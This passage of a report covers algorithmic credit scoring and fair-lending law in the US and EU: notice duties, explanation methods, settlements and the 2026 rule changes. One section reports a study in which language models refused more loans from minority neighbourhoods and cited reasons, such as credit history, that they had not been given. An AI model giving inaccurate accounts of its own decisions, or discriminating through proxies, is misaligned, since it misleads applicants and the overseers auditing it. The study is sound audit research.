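Laufer and colleagues also prove that an exhaustive search can be computationally infeasible, though they find that methods that need little computation often work well in practice. They warn that an alternative that meets the lender's needs could still leave borrowers worse off, including those it should help, for example by giving them loans they can't repay. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), they conclude that no purely numerical definition is adequate and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness.

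The public evidence on new Upstart applicants is limited. The monitor found that Model 2's improvement in approval rates was statistically significant among 100,000 applicants from early 2021. The monitor's test on later loans compared the accuracy of a different pair of models, but not their approval gaps.

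## Whether the reasons given for a refusal are the real ones

An audit like Upstart's requires data on thousands of applicants, but a refused applicant sees only her own result. In the United States, the lender must send her an adverse action notice stating its specific reasons. If the lender's model relies on a proxy, this notice may be her only chance to find out, provided the stated reasons are the ones that actually lowered her score.

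### What American lenders must disclose

Congress added the notice requirement to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. It expected that lenders who had to explain a refusal would be less likely to discriminate, and that applicants who knew the reasons could correct mistakes or improve their credit. The requirement also applies when a lender closes an account or makes its terms worse.

Under the Act's regulation, a lender must give the principal reasons for its decision, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. Telling an applicant that she didn't reach the required score is not enough. The lender must name a factor even if its connection with repayment is obscure, and the official commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example. But the lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against her.

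The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders not to use a model so opaque that they could not give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that ticking the closest reason on the checklist in the bureau's sample form is not enough if the model used something else. For example, if an applicant is refused because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable as the stated reason, even if the lender regards profession as a sign of future income.

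Under the second circular, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, since "purchasing history" is too vague. The bureau cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission accused the card company CompuCredit of reducing credit lines partly because customers had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

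The bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, in a Federal Register notice (2025). It said it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and made compliance less burdensome, and it raised no specific objection to either circular. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, points out that the mass withdrawal did not concern the merits of the guidance. The duty itself comes from the Act and its regulation, and the group still described it as binding in August 2026.

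Liput's (2026) trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* describes a similar "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026. This may be a mistaken reference to the 2022 circular, because the National Consumer Law Center cited only the withdrawn guidance when it discussed the duty three months later.

Even an accurate notice may reveal little about a proxy. In the earlier phone example, the lender could truthfully give "type of phone" as a reason. The applicant could not know that two thirds of the phone's weight came from its correlation with a protected group, though she might at least ask why the lender considered her phone.

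### Choosing a reference applicant

To find the reasons for a score, a lender usually compares the applicant with a reference applicant and calculates how much each variable contributes to the difference. If the model is a weighted sum, the contribution of variable j is

bⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ),

where bⱼ is the variable's weight, xⱼ is the applicant's value and rⱼ is the reference value.

Suppose a model adds 0.1 percentage points to the predicted risk of default for each percentage point of an applicant's card limit in use, and three points for each recent missed payment. It subtracts half a point for each year of credit history. The lender could compare a refused applicant with a typical applicant or with someone who barely qualified:

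| Variable | Refused applicant | Typical applicant | Contribution | Barely approved applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit in use | 80% | 30% | 5 points | 60% | 2 points |
| Years of credit history | 2 | 10 | 4 points | 4 | 1 point |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 3 points | 0 | 3 points |

The missed payment is the least important reason in the first comparison and the most important in the second. A notice limited to two reasons would therefore omit the missed payment under the first comparison and the short history under the second. Both lists are accurate, and the official commentary on the regulation accepts either kind of comparison. The second is probably more useful to an applicant who wants to qualify next time, because it shows how she differs from people who barely qualified.

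### Shapley values and correlated inputs

In a more flexible model, a variable's contribution can depend on the other variables. A missed payment might matter much more for someone with a short credit history than for someone with a long one. If the lender changes the reference applicant's values to the real applicant's one at a time, each variable's contribution depends on the order of the changes.

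The Shapley value solves this by averaging a variable's contribution over every possible order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. With two variables there are only two orders, so the Shapley value of the first is

½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1 and 2) − v(2)].

Here v is the prediction when only the variables in brackets are known. The variables' Shapley values add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the starting prediction. Ten variables have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so software for large models uses shortcuts or sampling.

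The formula doesn't specify what to assume about a variable that is not yet known. When inputs are correlated, the assumption can change which reason comes first.

Suppose a model predicts an applicant's risk of default from her income and the typical income in her neighbourhood. It adds three points to her predicted risk for every $10,000 her income is below average, and one point for every $10,000 her neighbourhood's is below average. Her income is $10,000 below average and her neighbourhood's is $20,000 below, so her predicted risk is five points above average. The two variables are correlated, and for every $10,000 one is below average, the other tends to be $5,000 below.

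One method replaces an unknown variable with its average. Another estimates it from the variable that is known. These are the predictions each method gives, in points above the average risk:

| What is known | Unknown variable set to its average | Unknown variable estimated from the other |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Her income | 3 | 3.5 |
| Her neighbourhood's income | 2 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |
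| **Shapley value of her income** | **3** | **1.75** |
| **Shapley value of her neighbourhood's income** | **2** | **3.25** |

In the second method, the neighbourhood alone suggests that her income is $10,000 below average, which is correct. Learning her actual income then adds nothing, so the neighbourhood gets most of the credit. The main reason for the refusal is therefore her income under the first method and her neighbourhood under the second, although the applicant and the model are the same. Since a neighbourhood can be a proxy for race, the choice of method could determine whether the notice draws attention to a possible proxy.

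The first method fits the American rule better because it follows what the model does with each input. The second can assign points to a variable that the model doesn't use. If the model didn't use the neighbourhood, the second method would still assign the neighbourhood half of the three points that come from her income. A lender that listed the neighbourhood as a reason would then be naming a factor it had not scored. However, the first method may require predictions for combinations that rarely occur, such as a 22-year-old with a 20-year credit history, and a flexible model's predictions for these can be unreliable.

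Correlation between inputs also makes the model's weights less certain. If two inputs contain nearly the same information, the lender can shift weight from one to the other with almost no loss of accuracy. Retraining the model could therefore change the reasons an applicant is given for a refusal without changing the decision.

In the early 2020s, FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on credit models. Some reliably identified variables that drove refusals, even in complex models, but no tool was best for every purpose, and the results depended on how the lender used the tool. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB cautioned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. People can also design a model or its explanations to hide its use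 of a protected characteristic.

### Reasons that weren't on Earnest's menu

Notices can also be wrong simply because the lender's form omits the real reason. *In the matter of Earnest Operations LLC*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, alleges that employees of the student lender Earnest who refused an application manually had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Employees allegedly picked another reason when the real one was missing, and at various times the menu left out some of the education variables that Earnest's models used, which included the rank of the applicant's school, the type of degree and the average default rate at the college.

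The attorney general alleged that Earnest's use of the college default rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white ones. If the list of reasons for refusal left out that rate, an applicant whose college had counted against her could have received a notice giving a different reason. She might then have tried to fix a problem she didn't have, and nothing in the notice would have led her to suspect a proxy.

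Earnest also used a model to generate reasons for refusals. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to guess why the scoring model had refused the application, because the employee couldn't see how it had reached its decision.

Earnest settled while denying the allegations, so no court tested the evidence. As part of a wider settlement, it agreed to adopt methods to ensure that it used interpretable models and that its notices gave specific, accurate reasons. It also had to be able to validate each reason on every notice. This is demanding because an explanation tool that is right for most applicants can still be wrong for a particular one.

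### Explanations under European law

European law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), better known as the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what this right requires. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court had found that the agency failed to give her the required information, but it was still unclear exactly what the agency had to tell her.

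The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the explanation of a credit decision must enable the person affected to understand and challenge it. According to *ECJ*, a report by the German news site heise online, people must be able to understand which of their data the agency used and how. A complicated formula would not meet this standard. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

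According to *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from the Swiss banking law centre CDBF, the agency does not have to publish its algorithm, but if it objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court. The regulator or court then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

The ruling covers credit agencies as well as the companies that use their scores. The law firm Arthur Cox traces this to the court's 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, a phone company could say it had only followed a score, while the agency could say it had not made the decision.

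European law therefore requires an explanation of how the data affected the result, which American law does not. This would help the applicant with the below-average income, because it could show her what the model would have predicted if she had lived elsewhere. But it would not show her whether the neighbourhood's weight came partly from its correlation with race, since finding that out requires data on other people.

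Colorado will require more disclosure than federal law does. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 2027 banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and let them correct errors. A complete list could reveal a variable that a short list of principal reasons leaves out, but with hundreds of inputs, customers couldn't tell from the list which ones mattered.

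### When a language model gives the reasons

A lender can calculate reasons for a conventional model's decision from the model's inputs and weights. A large language model can write reasons for its decision, but it may list factors that did not affect the decision. The same weakness affects AI models' written reasoning on other tasks.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested four language models on mortgage applications from 2023. They chose applications that lenders had refused in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas, all from neighbourhoods where at least half the residents were Black, at least half were Hispanic or at least 30% were Asian. They paired each neighbourhood with a mostly white one of similar income in the same metropolitan area, which gave them 8,373 pairs of applications.

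The two versions of an application had the same income, loan amount, debts and loan-to-value ratio, which compares the loan with the price of the house. They differed only in the neighbourhood's relative income and its share of minority residents. The models had to approve or refuse each version and, if they refused, choose from the nine standard reasons that American mortgage lenders report, such as credit history, collateral or "other".

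Three of the four models refused significantly more applications when the neighbourhood had a large minority population. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the same applications with a white neighbourhood, a difference of 77 refusals among 373 pairs. Since nothing about the applicants had changed, the neighbourhood data must have caused the difference.

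The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at almost the same rate (20.9% for both in the New York comparison), so an audit of approval rates alone would have missed the difference in the reasons it gave. Among applications it refused in both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 2.56 when it was white. It chose "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the white-neighbourhood ones. These figures come from at most 78 pairs, but Mistral-7B gave significantly more reasons for the minority version in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and group.

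Some of the reasons could not have come from the application, because the models received no information about anyone's credit history. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for financial work, gave credit history as a reason for 52.6% of the refusals in Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% of those in the matching white ones. The gap suggests that the model associated Black neighbourhoods with bad credit. A lender that copied these reasons into its notices would have misinformed roughly half of the refused applicants in both sets of neighbourhoods.

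Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral as a reason for refusal more often for minority neighbourhoods in 13 of 15 combinations, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical. Qwen2.5-7B was instructed to choose only meaningful reasons but gave an average of 4.5 to 6 of the nine possible ones, which leaves an applicant with very little idea of what to change.

The researchers also compared the models' reasons with those of the original lenders. They divided the number of reasons that appeared on both lists by the number of distinct reasons across the two lists. If a lender cited debt and credit history, and a model cited debt, collateral and "other", the score would be one out of four, or 0.25. Average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. Low scores are unsurprising because the lenders had credit records that the models did not. The difference between neighbourhoods is more informative. Three of the models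 agreed slightly less with the lender when given the real minority neighbourhood than when given the substituted white one, so most of the extra reasons were not ones the lender had given.

Real lenders' reasons also differ by race, but the pattern only partly matches the models'. An earlier analysis of lenders' reports from 2018 to 2021, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that lenders gave "other" as the reason more often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants, but gave insufficient collateral less often. In the models' output, both reasons appeared more often for minority neighbourhoods. An unexplained "other" is a particularly poor reason because the applicant can't dispute it or act on it. Under the American regulation, a lender that ticks "other" must add the specific reason.

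### Telling a model to ignore the neighbourhood

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the test with three additional instructions. One told the models to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and not to discriminate. Another told them that neighbourhood characteristics must not influence their decisions or reasons. The last told them to act as fair lending examiners and warned that using neighbourhood demographics would be illegal proxy discrimination. These are the average gaps in refusal rates, in percentage points:

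| Extra instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Obey the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as an examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood worked best overall. It cut Llama-3.1-8B's gap by more than half, to 5.6 points, but barely affected the finance model. The examiner instruction increased the gap for three of the four models. Some of these changes are too small to mean much, but no instruction came close to removing the gap in all four models.

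The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave. When Qwen2.5-7B was told to obey the law, it gave fewer reasons for refusals in Black neighbourhoods in Illinois than in the matching white ones (4.39 compared with 5.21). It also chose "other" for 68.1% of refusals in the Black neighbourhoods, compared with 41.7% in the white ones. After Llama-3.1-8B was told to ignore the neighbourhood, it cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in 10 of 15 combinations, which it had not done before.

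With no extra instruction, the four models gave "other" as the reason for refusal significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. The number rose to 35 when the models were told to obey the law and to 29 when they were told to act as examiners, but fell to 15 when they were told plainly to ignore the neighbourhood. The researchers conclude that fairness instructions may make models less specific. The instruction to ignore the neighbourhood was an exception, so a precise instruction may work better than a general appeal to fairness, though it is still not a reliable remedy.

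The study's design limits what it can show about lending. The prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority share, which a careful lender would have no reason to supply, so the models didn't have to infer it from an address or a combination of other inputs. The applications also lacked credit scores, savings and employment history, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would have with a full file. Lenders had refused all of the original applications, and the gaps might differ among stronger applicants.

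The models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Agarwal and colleagues did not test larger models, which might follow the instructions better or be better at inferring race from a file that doesn't mention it. They also used a chat format that differed from the one most of the models had been trained on, which could have weakened the effect of the anti-bias instructions in particular. No loan officer reviewed the decisions, as one might at a real lender.

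A lender considering a larger model could repeat the test on its own applications by changing only the neighbourhood and comparing the decisions and the reasons. It could also remove an input, such as the credit history, and check whether it still appears among the model's reasons.

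## Which legal remedies changed lenders' models

A lender can keep using the same model even if a notice tells an applicant exactly what counted against her. Regulators and courts, however, can bar a variable, order a lender to test its models, stop it from collecting certain data or prohibit a way of making decisions. The terms of these remedies are usually public. It is much harder to find out whether the model then treated people differently, because that takes approval and repayment records from before and after the change, which lenders rarely publish.

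### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million and to change how it builds and checks its models. The state's attorney general had alleged that Earnest's practices could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Earnest denied breaking any law and said it was settling to avoid the uncertainty of litigation.

In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office attributed the unlawful practices partly to Earnest's use of AI. But the settlement, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, defines an AI model as any algorithmic tool Earnest uses for automated lending decisions. That includes a simple points system like the one in the best-known allegation.

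Earnest began refinancing student loans in 2015. Its first model for these loans was a scorecard, in which people chose the variables and weights they thought would predict default. One variable was the cohort default rate, a federal measure of how often a college's former students default on their loans. Each applicant received a subscore based on their college's default rate, and a higher total score meant a lower interest rate. The variable allegedly caused a racial gap in both approvals and loan terms.

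Earnest removed the variable on 13 September 2017, nearly eight years before the settlement. The settlement gives no reason for the removal. In 2014, a federal regulator had barred Sallie Mae Bank from using the same rate. This may have influenced Earnest, but there is no evidence that it did.

The case is weak evidence about what machine learning does, because people, rather than a training procedure, chose the default rate as an input and set its weight. They included it because it seemed a sensible predictor, and a reviewer reading the list of inputs might have thought so too.

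Many of the other allegations were about human judgment. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model's decisions and prices, with no written policy on when to do so. They could offer better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm, even if the score called for a higher rate. A company policy had five pages of factors for them to consider but didn't explain how to weigh them. According to the attorney general, some applicants with similar finances got different results.

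One allegation bears on machine learning. Earnest started making new student loans in 2019, and the attorney general alleged that it designed the model for these loans, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Copying past decisions can preserve the effect of a deleted variable. Like the earlier model trained on loan officers' decisions, the new model could give lower scores for anything that correlates with past refusals, such as a type of degree common at colleges with high default rates. The settlement doesn't give enough detail to tell whether anything like this happened.

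Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders, before they could submit a full application. The attorney general alleged that this risked discrimination by national origin. Earnest ended the rule on 30 June 2023, two years before it settled.

### What Earnest had to do

The default-rate variable and the immigration rule were thus already gone, and the settlement only prevents Earnest from bringing them back. It also bars Earnest from using the rank of an applicant's school as an input. The document doesn't show whether Earnest was still using school rank in 2025. If it was, this ban was the settlement's most direct change to a working model.

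These bans differ in how well they guard against proxies. Earnest may not use school rank or the college default rate as inputs, but it may use other inputs that carry some of the same information, such as the type of degree. The ban on the immigration rule is broader because it also covers any model that replicates the rule, so Earnest can't delete the rule and then let a model learn to reject the same people.

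The settlement also requires Earnest to test its models every year for compliance with fair lending law. Events such as a new or updated model, a credible complaint from an employee or a change in industry practice may require extra tests. The attorney general had alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest's own policy required a written certification that each new lending criterion complied with its fair lending rules, but the compliance officer allegedly never received one.

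Earnest must keep an inventory of its models, including their training algorithms, data, parameters, dates of use and test results. For each application, it must record the inputs, the model's prediction, the decision, any price offered and, if it made the loan, whether the borrower fell behind on payments. An investigator could use these records to work out which version of a model Earnest used when it refused someone, and to compare predicted and actual default rates between groups, although they would probably have to estimate each borrower's race.

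Earnest's settlement doesn't specify which tests the company must run or how large a gap is too large. Upstart's private agreement led to more precise conditions, including a threshold for the adverse impact ratio. A lender in Earnest's position could test every year and still have wide discretion over how to respond to the results.

Earnest had 180 days to review its compliance, another 90 to correct any problems and another 60 to report to the attorney general. It must then file annual reports for three years. The attorney general can also demand raw data on Massachusetts customers. Earnest doesn't have to publish its reports, so outsiders can't tell whether approval rates or prices have changed for any group.

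### CompuCredit's undisclosed scoring

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead brought a deception case against the card company CompuCredit in 2008. CompuCredit had cut some customers' credit limits partly because of where they used their cards, and it had advertised a credit limit without telling customers that certain purchases could reduce it.

CompuCredit settled that December and agreed to credit customers with at least $114 million, largely by reversing fees. The sum doesn't measure the harm done by the scoring, because the case also covered misleading claims about fees and available credit. The complaint about the scoring was that CompuCredit had hidden it, so a lender could in principle address that complaint by disclosing the practice and keeping the model.

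Disclosure might still have some effect. Customers who know that a pawn shop visit can count against them when they apply for credit may pay in cash, which makes the signal less useful, and a lender may drop a variable that would embarrass it in public. But neither outcome depends on whether the variable was a proxy for a protected characteristic.

### Rulings on statistical scoring

A Finnish case directly addressed how a lender made its decisions. In 2015 a credit company refused a man credit to buy goods online. It had scored him on his age, sex, first language and place of residence, using default rates among people who shared these traits. It had not considered his income or his own payment record, which contained no defaults. He would have qualified if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish instead of Finnish.

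In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found this discriminatory. It ordered the company to stop the practice or face a fine of €100,000. The company could not defend itself by showing that the groups defaulted at different rates.

All credit scoring relies on statistics about other people, since a lender learns from past borrowers how much a missed payment matters. In this case, though, the inputs included nothing about the man's own finances or conduct. The ruling is therefore a strong precedent against openly scoring people by protected traits, but it is less useful against a model that leaves those traits out. If a company removed only first language from its inputs, its model could still partly infer it from the address, because Finland's Swedish speakers live mostly along the coast.

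The SCHUFA ruling of 2023 brought credit scores that lenders rely on heavily under stricter rules by treating them as automated decisions. European data protection law generally forbids decisions made solely by automated means if they significantly affect someone. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, but with safeguards such as the right to contest the decision.

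This ruling changed who has to justify a score, but it didn't require SCHUFA to remove any variable or adjust any weight. A lender could respond by giving its staff more say in the final decision without changing the score, which would add little protection if staff nearly always followed the score.

A related judgment on the same day had a clearer effect on the data. The court held that credit agencies may not keep records of a completed personal insolvency for longer than the public register does, which in Germany is six months. SCHUFA had kept them for three years but cut this to six months in the spring of 2023, after the court's adviser had recommended this outcome and before the judges ruled. From then on, SCHUFA could not count an insolvency against someone in a score once it had deleted the record. SCHUFA later announced a simpler score with 12 criteria that people could calculate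 for themselves, but it had several reasons to want one, and it is hard to say how much the rulings contributed.

### Keeping data away from lenders

A model can't use data that the lender never receives. This makes restrictions on data collection easier to check than restrictions on a model, because anyone can see which permissions an app requests.

In 2022 India's central bank told lenders to keep their apps from accessing borrowers' files, photos, contact lists or call logs. An app may ask for one-time access to the camera, microphone or location to sign up a customer and check their identity, with the customer's explicit consent. Since 2023 Google has barred personal loan apps on its Play store from reading users' contacts, photos or precise location. Both rules were mainly a response to abuse by some lenders, who had used contact lists to shame borrowers in front of friends and relatives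 and had threatened borrowers with their own photos.

These rules can remove some proxies as a side effect, such as contact lists, where the names may reveal a person's religion or ethnicity. But the rules cover only what an app can take from a phone. A telephone company that lends to its own customers already has their call records and doesn't need an app to get them.

The EU's new consumer credit directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, restricts both the collection and the use of data. When lenders assess whether someone can repay, they may not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health. They must rely on relevant information about income, spending and other economic circumstances. Whether an applicant types in lower case would probably not qualify.

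None of the ten signals from the German furniture shop came from a social network or required access to a phone's files, so the Indian rule and Google's policy would not block any of them. The European requirement of relevance might block some, but that will depend on how regulators and courts interpret "economic circumstances", and the directive has been in force for only a couple of weeks.

The EU's AI Act adds rules for the models themselves. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. They may also process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. With that data, they would have to guess at such traits less often than American auditors do.

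These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Even on the original timetable, they would have been in force for only four months by December 2026, which is too short to show an effect on borrowers.

### The end of the impact test in the federal credit rule

While Europe was adding duties, the United States removed one by changing the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 21 July 2026, the regulation has stated that the Act does not include the impact test. The change followed an April 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to eliminate impact liability as far as possible. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) gives the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) reasoning and responds to about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

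The bureau's main argument is about the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which makes it unlawful to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, partly because that law forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. That phrase describes a result, whatever the motive. The bureau found no comparable phrase in the credit law.

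The old regulation had relied on the statute's legislative history instead. When Congress extended the Act to race and other characteristics in 1976, a Senate report stated that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The report cited *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case in which the Supreme Court first accepted the impact test. The bureau considers this not enough to override the text Congress passed.

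*Inclusive Communities* weakens the bureau's argument because it also allowed impact claims under the housing law's section on home loans. That section has no phrase about results and reads much like the credit statute. The bureau replied that the section is accompanied by an exemption for property appraisers, and that this exemption would be pointless unless the section covered unintended effects. It argued that the credit statute's exemptions only protect conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about age. The distinction is reasonable, but the bureau itself notes that the court gave little explanation for its ruling on home loans.

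Opponents also pointed out that the credit statute lets courts consider how far a violation was intentional when they award punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The bureau holds that the wording could simply refer to degrees of intent. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) argues that 50 years of consistent interpretation by regulators and courts can't all have been mistaken. The history is less settled than this implies, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows impact claims. By the bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims, though one of those decisions was later vacated on other grounds, and two more have assumed without deciding that the claims are possible.

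The bureau also feared, as a policy matter, that the threat of disparate-impact claims leads lenders to consider race when they design their policies and to avoid policies that would expand credit overall. Opponents replied that its proposal gave no examples. The Upstart monitorship partly supports the concern about considering race, since the search for alternative models used estimates of race, though only to compare models and not to score applicants. The dispute over whether such a search counts as racial balancing closely resembles the one over fitting a model with race and scoring without it.

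### What remains of the law on proxies

Many commenters argued that the impact test matters most for AI models because it is hard to prove what a lender intended. The bureau answered that proxies and pretexts for discrimination remain illegal, and that liability under that test could burden AI developers and hold back models that expand access to credit. Its new official commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies, but only if the lender "designed or applied" them intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic.

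In the earlier phone example, nobody intended the phone to stand in for a protected group. Under the old test, an applicant could have argued that a corrected model would serve the lender's needs with a smaller gap between groups. Now she would have to show that someone at the company chose or used the phone to disadvantage the group.

The law is less clear if the lender tests its model, learns where the phone's weight comes from and still keeps the phone as an input. The Supreme Court's 1979 ruling on veterans suggests that knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. If so, a lender that kept the phone for accuracy would probably be safe. An applicant could reply that the phone improves accuracy mostly by indicating group membership, so the lender was knowingly using the group to set her terms. The new commentary doesn't settle which argument should win.

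Lenders asked the bureau to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to test their models. It declined, saying that the answer would need too much detail for a regulation and that it had no authority over other laws that still include an impact standard. It also left courts to decide whether a statistical gap alone can be evidence of intent. A cautious lender might conclude that it is safer not to test, since the results could later show what it knew. Congress tried to encourage lenders to test themselves in a 1996 amendment to the Act, but a lender that no longer faces impact claims has less to gain from testing.

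The new rule also prevents for-profit lenders from selecting people for special purpose credit programs by race, colour, national origin or sex. NCLC notes that the rule did not change the requirement to give reasons for a refusal.

Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the FTC stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August. The FTC, which once pursued CompuCredit, can still bring cases about deception or intentional discrimination, but a proxy that a model has learned by accident usually involves neither.

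### The lawsuits against the federal rule

Two groups of plaintiffs are asking courts to strike down the new rule. The first, which sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026, consists of two non-profit organisations, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI. *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), from the blog Consumer Finance Monitor, describes the consultancies' services as helping companies find and reduce bias in their credit models. Such firms have a commercial interest in the impact test, a sign that it created demand for testing. Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart's model, is among the law firms representing the plaintiffs.

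The fair lending groups suing the CFPB over its Regulation B rule argue that the rule contradicts the credit statute and that the bureau did not follow the required procedures. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) adds that they also challenge the appointment of the bureau's acting director, and say this alone makes the rule invalid. A court could therefore strike down the rule without deciding whether the statute includes an impact test.

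The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on schedule. According to the blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027, the loser will probably appeal, and the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the bureau.

The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and an association of community development groups filed the second suit on 29 October 2026 in a federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer reports that their lawyers come from NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund, which was also a party to the Upstart agreement. At the start of December 2026, the first case was still in its written stage, the second was only weeks old, and the new rule was in force.

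### Housing law and the states

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but an agency can't undo the Supreme Court's interpretation of the statute. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, where lenders have used alternative data most, applicants now depend mainly on state law, unless a court rejects the bureau's reading.

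Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, by NCLC's count, but not all of these laws clearly include an impact test. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that unequal effects may violate state law, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. In September, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported that California's legislature had passed a bill to increase the state's own enforcement in lending and housing.

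The Earnest case shows why the wording of state law matters. The attorney general brought it under Massachusetts consumer protection law, but she argued in part that using the college default rate violated the federal credit statute. A lender facing the same claim today would answer that the federal statute covers only intentional discrimination. The attorney general also alleged that using the variable was an unfair practice in itself, and that argument doesn't depend on the bureau's view.

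New Jersey has spelled out an impact test in the most detail. In December 2025, its Division on Civil Rights adopted a rule that covers home lending, jobs and housing. State officials have said that the rule's provisions on automated decision tools apply to lenders. The underlying state law also protects more characteristics than the federal credit statute, including disability and gender identity (Holland & Knight, 2026).

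The Mortgage Bankers Association sued on 3 September 2026 to block New Jersey's rule. Romero (2026) describes its objections in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association says the rule lets someone challenging a lender rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, without having to show that the gap between groups is large or statistically significant. In housing and home lending, the business must also prove that there was no less discriminatory way to reach its goal.

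If this description is right, the last requirement is hard to meet. A failed search doesn't prove that no fairer model exists, so a lender with a flexible model could never meet the requirement if a court applied it literally. A court would more likely accept a well-documented search, and the rule would then give lenders a strong reason to carry one out.

The association argues that the only sure way to avoid liability is to consider race, which federal law forbids. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents it, says that *Inclusive Communities* allowed impact claims only with safeguards against this, such as proof that a specific policy caused the gap, and accuses New Jersey of discarding them. The argument is stronger if a small gap in census data really is enough to start a case. But lenders can also reduce their risk by searching for a model with a smaller gap, although opponents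 of the impact test might object to that too.

The lawsuit also contains some indirect evidence about the rule's effect, because the association complains that every member lending in New Jersey must now pay to check whether its underwriting and pricing produce uneven results. The association has a reason to exaggerate the cost, but the checks it describes are the ones Earnest allegedly never did. No judge had ruled on the case when Romero reported it the next day.

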